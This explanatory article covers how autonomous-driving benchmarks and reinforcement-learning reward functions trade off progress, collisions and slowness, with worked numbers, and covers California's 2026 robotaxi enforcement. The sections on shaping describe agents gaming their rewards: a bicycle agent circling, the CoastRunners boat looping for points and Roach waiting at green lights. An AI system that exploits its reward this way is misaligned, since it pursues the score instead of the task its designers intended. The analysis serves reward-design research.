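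Slow driving does not count as a violation, as in the driving score, but any other violation makes the route a failure. Running the first red light removes all 100 points, and running later ones removes nothing, so this measure is the extreme case of shrinking deductions for repeated violations. No one has to choose a size for each deduction, but a car that rolls through one stop sign gets the same score as a car that hits three pedestrians.

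The two measures can rank planners differently. Wang and colleagues collected these published results:

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffRefiner | 87.10 | 71.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.15 | 70.0% |

A successful route has a driving score of 100, so the average score of the failed routes can be calculated from the table. DiffRefiner succeeded on more routes, but its failed routes average about 55 points, compared with about 64 for SparseDriveV2. The difference in success rate is only three of the 220 routes, which is too few to say much about which planner is more often flawless.

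### Why the averages don't multiply

Benchmarks calculate a score for each route or scene and then average the scores. Applying the formula to the averages of the components gives a different answer. Suppose a car completes one route but hits a pedestrian, and drives 20% of another without a violation. Its scores are 50 and 20, which average 35. Its average completion is 60% and its average penalty factor is 0.75, which multiply to 45.

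The difference is the covariance of the two parts, a measure of whether they tend to be high on the same routes:

$$\overline{R\,P} = \overline{R}\;\overline{P} + \operatorname{cov}(R, P)$$

CARLA's *Previous Challenges* reports that the runner-up in 2020 had an average route completion of 23.2% and an average penalty factor of 0.72. Their product is 16.7, but its driving score was 13.49. The covariance between route completion and penalty factor was negative, so the routes on which the car got furthest tended to have the heaviest penalties. This is plausible, because a car that gets stuck at the start has few chances to hit anything. For the winner, the product of the averages was 24.4, close to its driving score of 24.98.

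In NAVSIM the error usually goes the other way. The planner TransFuser scores 84.0, but its average components give only 80.1. Failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that is already at zero has nothing more to lose. The error can even reverse a ranking, as it does for two planners in Wang and colleagues' collection:

| | SafeDrive | SparseDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 99.5 | 98.5 |
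| Drivable area | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| Time to collision | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Progress | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| Formula applied to these averages | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Actual PDMS | 91.6 | 92.0 |

(Both have at least 99.9 for comfort.) *S2Planner* (2026) therefore warns against reconstructing a total from the averaged columns. Similarly, *CodeWAM* notes that in the two-stage test, multiplying the overall averages of the two stages does not give the official score.

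Subtraction would avoid the problem if it had no floor, since the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. With the floor, the two can differ slightly. Del Egido Sierra and colleagues' 2019 entry averaged 60.48 route points and 9.9 points of deductions, a difference of 50.58, but its total was 52.63. The floor probably explains the gap, because it cancels any part of a deduction that would take a route's score below zero.

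### Different drives with the same score

Under CARLA's current rules, cars with quite different problems for their developers to fix can get the same score. A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian gets 50 points. So does a car that completes its route but runs a red light and hits a lamp post, because the penalties for those two violations, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1, which is the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. A car that drives half the route without a violation and then gets stuck also gets 50.

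In the SafeDrive comparison, SparseDriveV2 loses more points on the collision component, 1.5 against 0.5, but its extra progress more than makes up for this and gives it the higher total, 92.0 against 91.6. Someone who saw only the totals might reasonably conclude that SparseDriveV2 was slightly better at everything.

Larger differences can be hidden in the total in the same way. In a March 2026 snapshot of the two-stage leaderboard, Cao and colleagues list SimScale at 53.2 and GuideFlow at 51.5. In the first stage, SimScale makes less progress (69.6 against 79.6) and does far worse on extended comfort (28.4 against 58.2). In the second stage, it does better on collisions (94.5 against 91.4) and on staying on the road (94.2 against 89.5), and the gates give those components more influence. A passenger would probably notice the difference at once, although the totals are less than two points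 apart.

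## Choosing how much each violation costs

The size of a deduction determines how much a violation counts relative to everything else in the score. Under CARLA's current rules, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score as much as driving only half the route, since either leaves the car with 50 points.

Penalties can also be compared with each other. Hitting a pedestrian now carries the same penalty as ignoring four stop signs or running two and a half red lights. In the 2019 challenge, it deducted 9 points, as much as running three red lights and equal to the points earned for driving 9% of the route. The penalty has hardly changed relative to the one for red lights, but it has grown more than fivefold relative to the credit for distance.

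Other designers choose very different rates. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) presents a benchmark for driving by vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Its scoring takes Bench2Drive as a model but has much heavier deductions for collisions. These are the scores for a completed route with one event, if the car otherwise drives efficiently and stays on its route:

| Event | CARLA 2.1 | *DriveHierarchy* |
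|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 50 | 0 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 59 | 20 |
| Hitting a static object | 63 | 30 |
| Scenario timeout | 71 | 70 |

The penalty for a timeout is almost the same in the two benchmarks, but hitting a vehicle is penalised as heavily as 1.75 timeouts in CARLA and about 4.5 timeouts in the newer benchmark.

As with NAVSIM's gates, a zero for hitting a pedestrian is still only a deduction when the benchmark averages over many drives, because high scores on other drives can offset it. Suppose one car finishes every route but hits a pedestrian on one route in ten. Another car never hits anything but completes only 89% of each route on average. The first car averages 95 points under CARLA's rules and 90 under the stricter rules, while the second gets at most 89 under either. Only a fixed limit on collisions, instead of a deduction, would rule out the first car.

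The value of progress is uncertain too, because completing half a route may be worth much less than half of a completed trip. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both make 50% progress on average, but Knox and colleagues would rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway to work.

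### A crash against a parked car

In the same article, Knox and colleagues tested the exchange rates in published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, the newest from 2020, and studied 10 of them in depth, mostly with help from the original researchers. The results only describe work from 2020 and earlier, but the same tests work on any score.

The first test by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a collision appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

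One of the seven is the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used in CARLA's first experiments:

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o)$$

Here Δd is progress in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage, which Knox and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1. The last two terms measure how far the car overlaps the pavement and the oncoming lane. For a car that crashes at 60 km/h halfway along a one-kilometre route, the return is 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501, while the parked car gets 0. On that damage scale, wrecking the car lowers the return by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The learner's only reason to avoid crashing is that a collision ends the run, so the car loses the 500 points it could have earned on the second half.

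Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout has a similar problem. A collision loses the car 10 points, but the car earns up to 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving, so it can earn those points back in about 0.2 seconds.

Two reward functions passed this test. Isele and colleagues designed one in 2018 for crossing intersections, and Cai and colleagues designed the other in 2019 for driving through crowds. The returns for all four are:

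| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For Cai and colleagues' crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed on the penalty. The value here includes it and agrees with their final result.)

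These returns depend on assumptions that Knox and colleagues made. Where a publication gave no route length, they usually assumed one kilometre. They also left out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, although nearly all the original researchers used it in training. In most cases, the returns for the crash and the parked car differ so much that other assumptions would probably not reverse their order. One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

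### How much crashing a penalty allows

A reward function can rate a certain crash below staying parked and still make very dangerous driving worthwhile. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, the level of risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If p is the probability of arriving safely and G is the return, the indifference point is the value of p that solves

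$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of successful drives for each crash. The drive with the crash adds another half route, so for a route of length L,

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

Suppose a completed 10 km route earns 100 points, a parked car gets 0, and a crash costs C points. A crash halfway then gives a return of 50 − C, and the first equation becomes

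$$0 = 100\,p + (1-p)(50 - C), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C-50}{100}$$

Putting this into the second equation gives

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{C-50}{100} + 0.5\right) \times 10 = \frac{C}{10}$$

The result makes sense because the car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it needs C/10 kilometres to earn back the C points deducted for a crash. With C = 250, driving breaks even at one crash per 25 km, for instance two complete routes and one crash after 5 km. A designer who picks 250 because it looks large next to 100 may therefore get a car that crashes that often. For driving to break even at one crash per million kilometres, C has to be 10 million.

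The same calculation gives 0.11 km per crash for Isele and colleagues' reward function and 1.02 km for Cai and colleagues'. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. Even under the stricter of the two reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers and still be acceptable. None of the nine reward functions required a lower crash rate than that of the drunk drivers.

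By that ratio, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km and the average driver of that age about once every 75,000 km. In the 10 km example, C would have to be about 20,000 to match the drunk teenager and 750,000 to match the average driver.

The indifference point is a minimum standard, and a learner still earns more reward for every further crash it avoids. But it shows how much crashing would be acceptable under a reward function if the car never improved.

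Penalties for waiting lower this minimum. Suppose the parked car in the example gets −50 instead of 0. With C still at 250, the ratio p/(1 − p) falls from 2 to 1, and driving breaks even at one crash per 15 km instead of one per 25 km. Waiting can even score worse than a certain crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) repeats Knox and colleagues' example of a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle, where the penalties for lack of progress can add up until they exceed the penalty for hitting the obstacle.

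CARLA's driving score also fails the parked-car test. A parked car scores zero, and no car can score lower. A car that hits another vehicle halfway along the route and stops there scores 50 × 0.588, or about 29. With *DriveHierarchy*'s factors, the same drive scores 10, or 0 if the car hits a pedestrian instead, which is the same as staying parked. This does little harm on a leaderboard, where every car has to attempt the route, but it matters if someone uses the score to train a car that can decide whether to set off.

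### What later rewards still leave out

The 2024 review suggests that the problem persisted after Knox and colleagues' survey. Abouelazm and colleagues cite 12 works that use the simplest kind of safety reward, a fixed penalty for any collision and zero otherwise, so a low-speed scrape receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Researchers set the penalty by hand, and its effect depends on the size of the other rewards.

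Some researchers vary the penalty by what the car hits or by the damage, although damage is very hard to calculate outside a simulator. Another option is to use the car's speed v, in metres per second, at the moment of impact:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

Cai and colleagues used this formula with x = 1,000. The penalty is then about 2,400 points for a collision at 5 km/h and about 193,000 for one at 50 km/h, or 80 times as much. Squaring the speed is reasonable because the energy of a moving car also grows with the square of its speed.

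Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity and on who was hit, together with a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as leaving too little time before a possible collision. They also list nine publications whose reward functions leave out comfort. This omission amounts to setting the penalty for discomfort to zero, so a car can brake and swerve as hard as possible for even the smallest gain in progress.

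### The car that learns not to move

These low penalties have a practical explanation. With C set at 10 million, a beginner that crashes once per kilometre earns 10 points and loses 10 million for each kilometre it drives. Staying parked scores better until the car crashes less than once per million kilometres. A car that learns by trial and error will probably discover this early, stop moving and never get the practice it needs.

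Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously and point out that such a car has correctly learned that its driving isn't safe enough. But they reject low penalties as the solution, because a penalty that works for a beginner is too small for a better driver. The true reward defines the task, which does not change as the car improves.

They suggest keeping the true collision weight fixed and training with a separate, temporary weight that starts low and rises until it equals the true one. From then on the car learns from the true reward, so the early leniency no longer affects which behaviour is best. Developers can also begin with a car that already drives fairly well.

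In the 10 km example, a car that crashes once per 25 km still gains from driving as long as C is below 250, so the trainer might start with C at 200. Once the car manages 1,000 km per crash, the trainer could raise C to 8,000, and keep raising it in this way up to 10 million.

Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule without testing it, and the last stages look difficult. A car that travels at 36 km/h and makes ten decisions a second makes one per metre, so if it crashes once per million kilometres, it makes a billion decisions between crashes. The full penalty then applies to an event that almost never occurs in training, which is a good reason to add penalties for near misses, as Abouelazm and colleagues recommend.

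### The price of slowness

Benchmarks deal with excessive caution by deducting points for slow driving, so their designers also have to decide how serious slowness is relative to other violations. A car that received CARLA 2.1's maximum deduction at all four speed checks would finish its route with 38 points, while one that drove at normal speed but hit a pedestrian would finish with 50. The slow car would have to crawl the whole way to score this low.

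*DriveHierarchy* caps the penalty for slowness at 30% of the score, because travel time makes up 30% of its efficiency factor. A car that takes twice the reference time loses 7.5%.

Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with the slow-driving penalty and 73.86 without it. The eight-point difference is an upper estimate of the penalty's effect, because the time limits also differ.

The choice may also affect rankings. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, VAD scores higher than UniAD under CARLA's rules (39.42 to 37.72) but lower under Bench2Drive's (42.35 to 45.81). The two pairs of scores come from different publications, so the rules may not be the only cause of the reversal.

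Penalizing slowness is reasonable, because a car that blocks the road is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. But raising this penalty without also raising the collision penalty makes collisions count for less relative to slowness.

### Setting weights by trial and error

Eight of the research teams in Knox and colleagues' survey described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error. They chose what to reward and penalise, gave each item a weight, trained a car and looked at how it drove. Then they adjusted the weights or the list and trained again until they were satisfied.

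This method catches obvious failures. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards they reviewed, perhaps because their designers had noticed such behaviour and changed the weights. But the final weights suit the learning algorithm, training time and roads that the designers used. If the designers then compare several algorithms, the one they used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Tuning also tends to keep collision penalties low, since a designer whose car won't move will probably reduce the penalty.

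Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Researchers may tune extra rewards that only help the car learn, as long as they keep these separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if watching the car has taught them something about what they want. In both cases, they need a reason to change a weight other than that the car now drives better.

Overlapping penalties make it harder to see the total deduction for a violation. If a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs, it deducts twice for the same dent. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car, and counting the repairs only once.

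A formula can help account for overlap. *DriveHierarchy* measures how strongly models' scores on its different question-answering tasks correlate and gives less weight to tasks that largely repeat others. But correlations don't measure how bad a violation is, since two violations that always occur together could both be trivial or both be deadly.

### Prices in money

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money. The return of a drive would then be how much it changes the expected net profit of everyone affected, including people outside the car. Fuel, repairs and fares already have prices, and economists have methods for estimating what people would pay for less tangible things.

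The value of a statistical life puts a price on preventing a death, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2020.

This is enough to work out the collision weight, C. Suppose the 10 km trip is worth $20, one crash in 200 kills somebody, and the average crash also causes $12,000 of damage. The expected cost of a crash is then $11.6 million / 200 + $12,000 = $70,000. Since 100 points correspond to $20, each point is worth 20 cents, so C is 350,000 points and driving breaks even at one crash per 35,000 km.

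That is far stricter than any reward function in the survey, but a car that crashes about twice as often as the average 16- or 17-year-old would still be acceptable under it. The example leaves out injuries, which would raise the price. It also shows the main advantage of using money, which is that people can check and dispute each assumption separately, as they can't with a penalty of 250. Someone who thinks that one crash in 100 is fatal can change that number and get C = 640,000.

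Measuring outcomes in money still leaves open whose interests count. The passenger gains from the trip, while a pedestrian carries part of the risk without agreeing to it, and simply adding up the amounts treats the two alike. The value of a trip is also hard to know. In Knox and colleagues' example, a passenger going to a drug store may need urgent medicine or just want a snack.

### Letting the passenger choose

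Some trade-offs are a matter of taste, and the passenger can set those. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one policy that takes weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness as input. They drew the weights at random for each training run, so a passenger can change them later without retraining the policy. In the CARLA simulator, average speed rose with the weight on speed and fell with the weight on comfort.

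Passengers cannot change the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and speeding, which belong to a fixed core reward. This is sensible, because much of the harm from a crash falls on other people. But a passenger can still weaken the collision penalty relative to the reward for speed by putting more weight on speed, because driving fast then earns more points while the penalty stays the same.

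### The law's tariff

Knox and colleagues found several obstacles to copying the penalties that lawmakers have set for traffic offences. These penalties include fines, time lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. They also leave out harm to other people, and someone would have to encode the rules for every region.

Legal fines are also hard to use as deductions because police do not catch every offence. If a red-light offence carries a $500 fine and police catch one offence in 50, the expected fine is $10 per offence. A simulator that detects every offence and deducts $500 each time is 50 times as strict as the law in practice. A designer who bases deductions on legal fines has to choose between the $500 fine and the $10 expected fine.

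Points on a driving licence give different offences a common unit. Each offence adds points to the driver's record. The driver can carry on after the first offence but can lose the licence after collecting too many points within a set period, so the consequences grow with repetition. CARLA's formula does the opposite, since the first violation lowers the score the most.

A driverless car has no driving licence, so it cannot be given penalty points. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that police could issue traffic citations only to a licensed person. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

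According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an alleged violation may issue a notice, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours. An officer who thinks the driving created a risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to forward a notice in time.

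So the procedure has two levels of seriousness but no points. The car-news site Wheelfront points out that the notice also carries no fine. Critics cited by the trucking magazine Land Line complain that the underlying law does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice.

A limit like the one for human drivers would be hard to apply to a fleet. A thousand cars running the same software cover in a day what one driver might cover in several years, so a handful of offences in a year could be an excellent record for the fleet. A fair limit would have to count offences per kilometre.

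The main penalty is a restriction on the company's permit. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, when public safety requires it. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, the engineering professor Ahmed Banafa expects the new rules to force companies to improve, while state senator Dave Cortese doubts that they will change much in the short term.

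Some offences carry fines, which can work like ordinary prices. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that San Francisco gave the robotaxi company Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. The rate rose from 11 tickets a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. The increase may only reflect more Waymo cars on the road, but the fines did not stop the illegal parking.

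California will also fine robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). This rule has the same weakness as a pass-or-fail check in a benchmark, because a car that blocks a fire engine for 29 minutes stays below the limit.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its stronger power when it changed Waymo's permit to bar the company's driverless cars from all of California's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the incidents that led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

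Waymo said the construction-zone incident involved no collisions or injuries. CARLA's list of violations doesn't include entering a closed lane, so a car that did this without hitting anything might have lost no points. The DMV considered the risk and the repetition. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV's freeway restriction stays until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. On 20 November the company was still working on the fix for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

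Waymo's cars stopped driving on the freeway after a few harmless incidents in construction zones, even though Waymo says they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In a weighted average, that record could easily have outweighed the incidents.

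## Using deductions as a training signal

A single score at the end of a drive is enough to evaluate a driving program, but training it also requires working out which actions to change. Most of the driving programs in this section learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The program drives for a while, adds up the reward that followed each action, and compares each total with what it had predicted for that situation. It then raises the probability of actions that did better than predicted, lowers the probability of the others, and drives again.

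The reward that follows an action is the return from that step onwards, usually with a discount:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If it is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes.

### Credit and blame

The credit-assignment problem is the task of finding which actions deserve credit or blame. Deducting points at the moment of a violation makes this easier, because nothing the car did afterwards can be to blame.

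Discounting narrows the search further. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a penalty counts at 90% of its size for an action one second earlier, 37% for one ten seconds earlier and 0.2% for one a minute earlier. This works well when late braking causes a collision, but badly when the mistake was choosing the wrong lane a minute before the exit.

Discounting shrinks rewards for distant goals in the same way. A 100-point reward for arriving a minute from now is currently worth only 0.24 points, so it can easily have little effect on learning.

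Discounting also rewards haste, since the same progress is worth more if it comes sooner. *MILER* (2026), which trains a car to drive in unstructured surroundings, sets γ to 1 to prevent this, although this choice makes training harder.

### Hints for the learner

Designers often respond to the credit-assignment problem with reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide how the agent drives. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) rewarded a car in CARLA at every step for driving at a desired speed and staying near the middle of its lane. The car learned to weave gently around the middle, because this earned almost as much as driving straight. They therefore added a reward for pointing in the direction of the lane.

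Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did. The shaping encouraged behaviours such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking other vehicles, never changing lanes and steering straight ahead.

Eight of the 13 were among the publications that Knox and colleagues studied in depth. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the hints wouldn't harm learning, such as a guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using reward shaping. One of those, by Jaritz and colleagues, reported the drawback that its racing cars missed the best line partly because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

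A better learner may earn more from the hints while driving worse, just as a chess program can capture pieces but lose the game. Trade-offs between things people really want, such as burning extra fuel to avoid a collision, don't carry this risk if the weights are right.

### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

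Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half. Each lap therefore adds about 60 points, and the bicycle can keep circling for as long as the run lasts.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop, found by an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

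### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. For each move from s to the next state s′, the learner receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Consider a run that starts in state s_0 and ends after T steps in s_T. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

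$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends only on where the run started. The hints therefore shift the return of every policy from that starting point by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

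For the bicycle, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, with γ = 1. Riding 60 metres closer earns 60 points and riding 60 metres further away loses 60, so a lap earns nothing overall. Riding to the goal from 500 metres away earns 500 points, whichever path the bicycle takes.

The factor γ in the formula matters whenever the learner discounts future rewards. Suppose two neighbouring places have potentials of 0 and 3, and γ is 0.99. Moving to the higher one gains 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 points. Moving back loses 3 points, discounted to 2.97 because the loss comes one step later, so the round trip gains nothing. Without γ in the formula, the bicycle would gain 3 points and then lose 2.97, a net gain of 0.03 for going back and forth.

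Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based hints always preserve the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward can change it unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen points out that the hints also preserve near-optimal policies, which matters because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

The ideal potential is the best return the agent can still achieve from each state. Designers don't know that number, since finding it is the purpose of training, but they can estimate it. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crossing a grid loses one point per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. A reasonable estimate is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

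Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, these hints have the same effect as using the potential as the learner's initial estimates. The hint is then a first guess that experience can correct. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice, cited by Knox and colleagues, to put knowledge about good behaviour into the learner's starting point rather than its reward.

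### Where the guarantee stops

Potential-based hints don't change which policy scores best, even when the underlying reward is wrong. If the collision penalty is too low, the highest-scoring policy takes too many risks with or without the hints.

Whether potential-based hints would have stopped the boat from circling depends on which reward is treated as the true one. OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, which did not directly reward progress around the course. Circling in the lagoon scored higher than finishing normally, and adding potential-based hints would not have changed this, so OpenAI needed a different reward. DeepMind (2020) instead describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. On that view, potential-based hints would have avoided the problem.

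The potential of the final state also matters. Suppose the potential is the number of metres driven, γ is 1, and a crash ends the run after 500 metres. If the potential stays at 500, the car keeps 500 points from the hints despite crashing, while a parked car gets none. Setting the final potential to zero removes those points on the last step.

A potential also cannot make the car stay in its lane for the whole drive. If the potential is minus the distance from the lane centre, a car that drifts one metre to the side loses about one point and then almost nothing more, even if it stays there for a kilometre. A designer who values lane-keeping for its own sake has to include it in the true reward.

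Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that the learner will find it quickly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary hints on a humanoid robot. The potential-based hints sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to the size of the weights. This is useful because designers usually set those weights by trial and error.

### Waiting at a green light

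Roach is a driving program that learned in CARLA and then served as a teacher for camera-based programs. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained it with hints much like those of Toromanoff and colleagues. At every step without a violation, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|v - v^*|}{6} - 0.5\,d - |\theta| - 0.1\,k$$

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, d is its distance from the centre of the route in metres, and θ is the angle between the car and the route in radians. The term k is 1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the last step and 0 otherwise. The desired speed v* is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light.

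Hand-written rules detect the obstacles, and faults in those rules affected how Roach drove. Zhang and colleagues report that it slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes on the freeway because the detector treated them as obstacles. It also tended to collide after right turns because the detector did not cover that side of the car. They suggested either a better detector or a less artificial reward.

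Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained Roach on newer CARLA routes and found another fault, which was that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. A car standing still at a red light is at the desired speed, so it earns a full point per step, as much as a car that drives perfectly. When the light turns green, the waiting car earns nothing until the next red phase, but CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly.

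Suppose a light is red 80% of the time. A car that never moves averages 0.8 points per step. A beginner drives at the right speed but is 0.4 metres off centre, is angled 0.1 radians the wrong way and keeps correcting its steering. It earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 points per step and may also crash, so it would do better to stay still.

Roach's training rules end a run after the car has stood still for 90 seconds. But Roach makes ten decisions a second and uses a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so an event 90 seconds away counts for about 0.01% of its full value. The rule therefore gives a car that has just stopped almost no incentive to move.

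Many of the training runs eventually got past this stage. Jaeger and colleagues report that one fully trained car still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. They presume it slowed to catch the next red phase. Caution at junctions could produce the same pattern, but the waiting seen earlier in training makes their explanation plausible.

### Paying only for progress

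Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of hints with a reward based on progress:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_j p_{j,t} - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a full route is worth 100 points. Each p is a soft penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is a small terminal penalty for some violations that end the run. In CARLA, these are the soft penalties:

| Behaviour | Factor |
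|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane | 0 |
| Distance from the lane centre | 1 at the centre, falling to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | 1 at the limit, falling to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course to hit something within a second | 0.5 |
| Rough driving | 1 to 0.5, depending on how many of six comfort limits the car breaks |

Suppose a car covers one metre per step on a one-kilometre route, earning 0.1 points per step. If it is 4 km/h over the limit and too close to the car ahead, it earns only 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 points for that step. The penalties for near-collisions and rough driving last for 500 steps, so at this speed one near-collision can take away up to 25 of the route's 100 points.

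A stationary car makes no progress, so it earns nothing, even if it is well positioned or waiting at a traffic light. A car can't earn more than the 100 points available for the route by driving in loops.

Jaeger and colleagues say their reward specifies only what to do, not how to do it. The lane-centre factor is an exception, because it is the kind of hint that Knox and colleagues criticise. However, it can only reduce the reward for progress, so the car earns nothing just for staying in the centre. Without this factor, the car still learned to drive but ignored the lanes.

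### Ending the run as a penalty

If CaRL, the resulting driving program, has a collision, the run ends and the car loses any reward it could still have earned. In CARLA, the run also ends if the car leaves the road, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from its route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is only one point for collisions and red lights, and zero for the rest. Jaeger and colleagues keep it small so that a program early in training still gains from trying to drive.

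Without discounting, a crash after 10% of the route loses 91 points, and one after 95% loses 6. Discounting narrows this gap. At 0.1 points per step and γ = 0.99, future progress is worth at most 10 points at any moment. That progress is still worth 6.3 points when 100 metres remain, and it falls below the one-point terminal penalty only in the last 10 metres or so.

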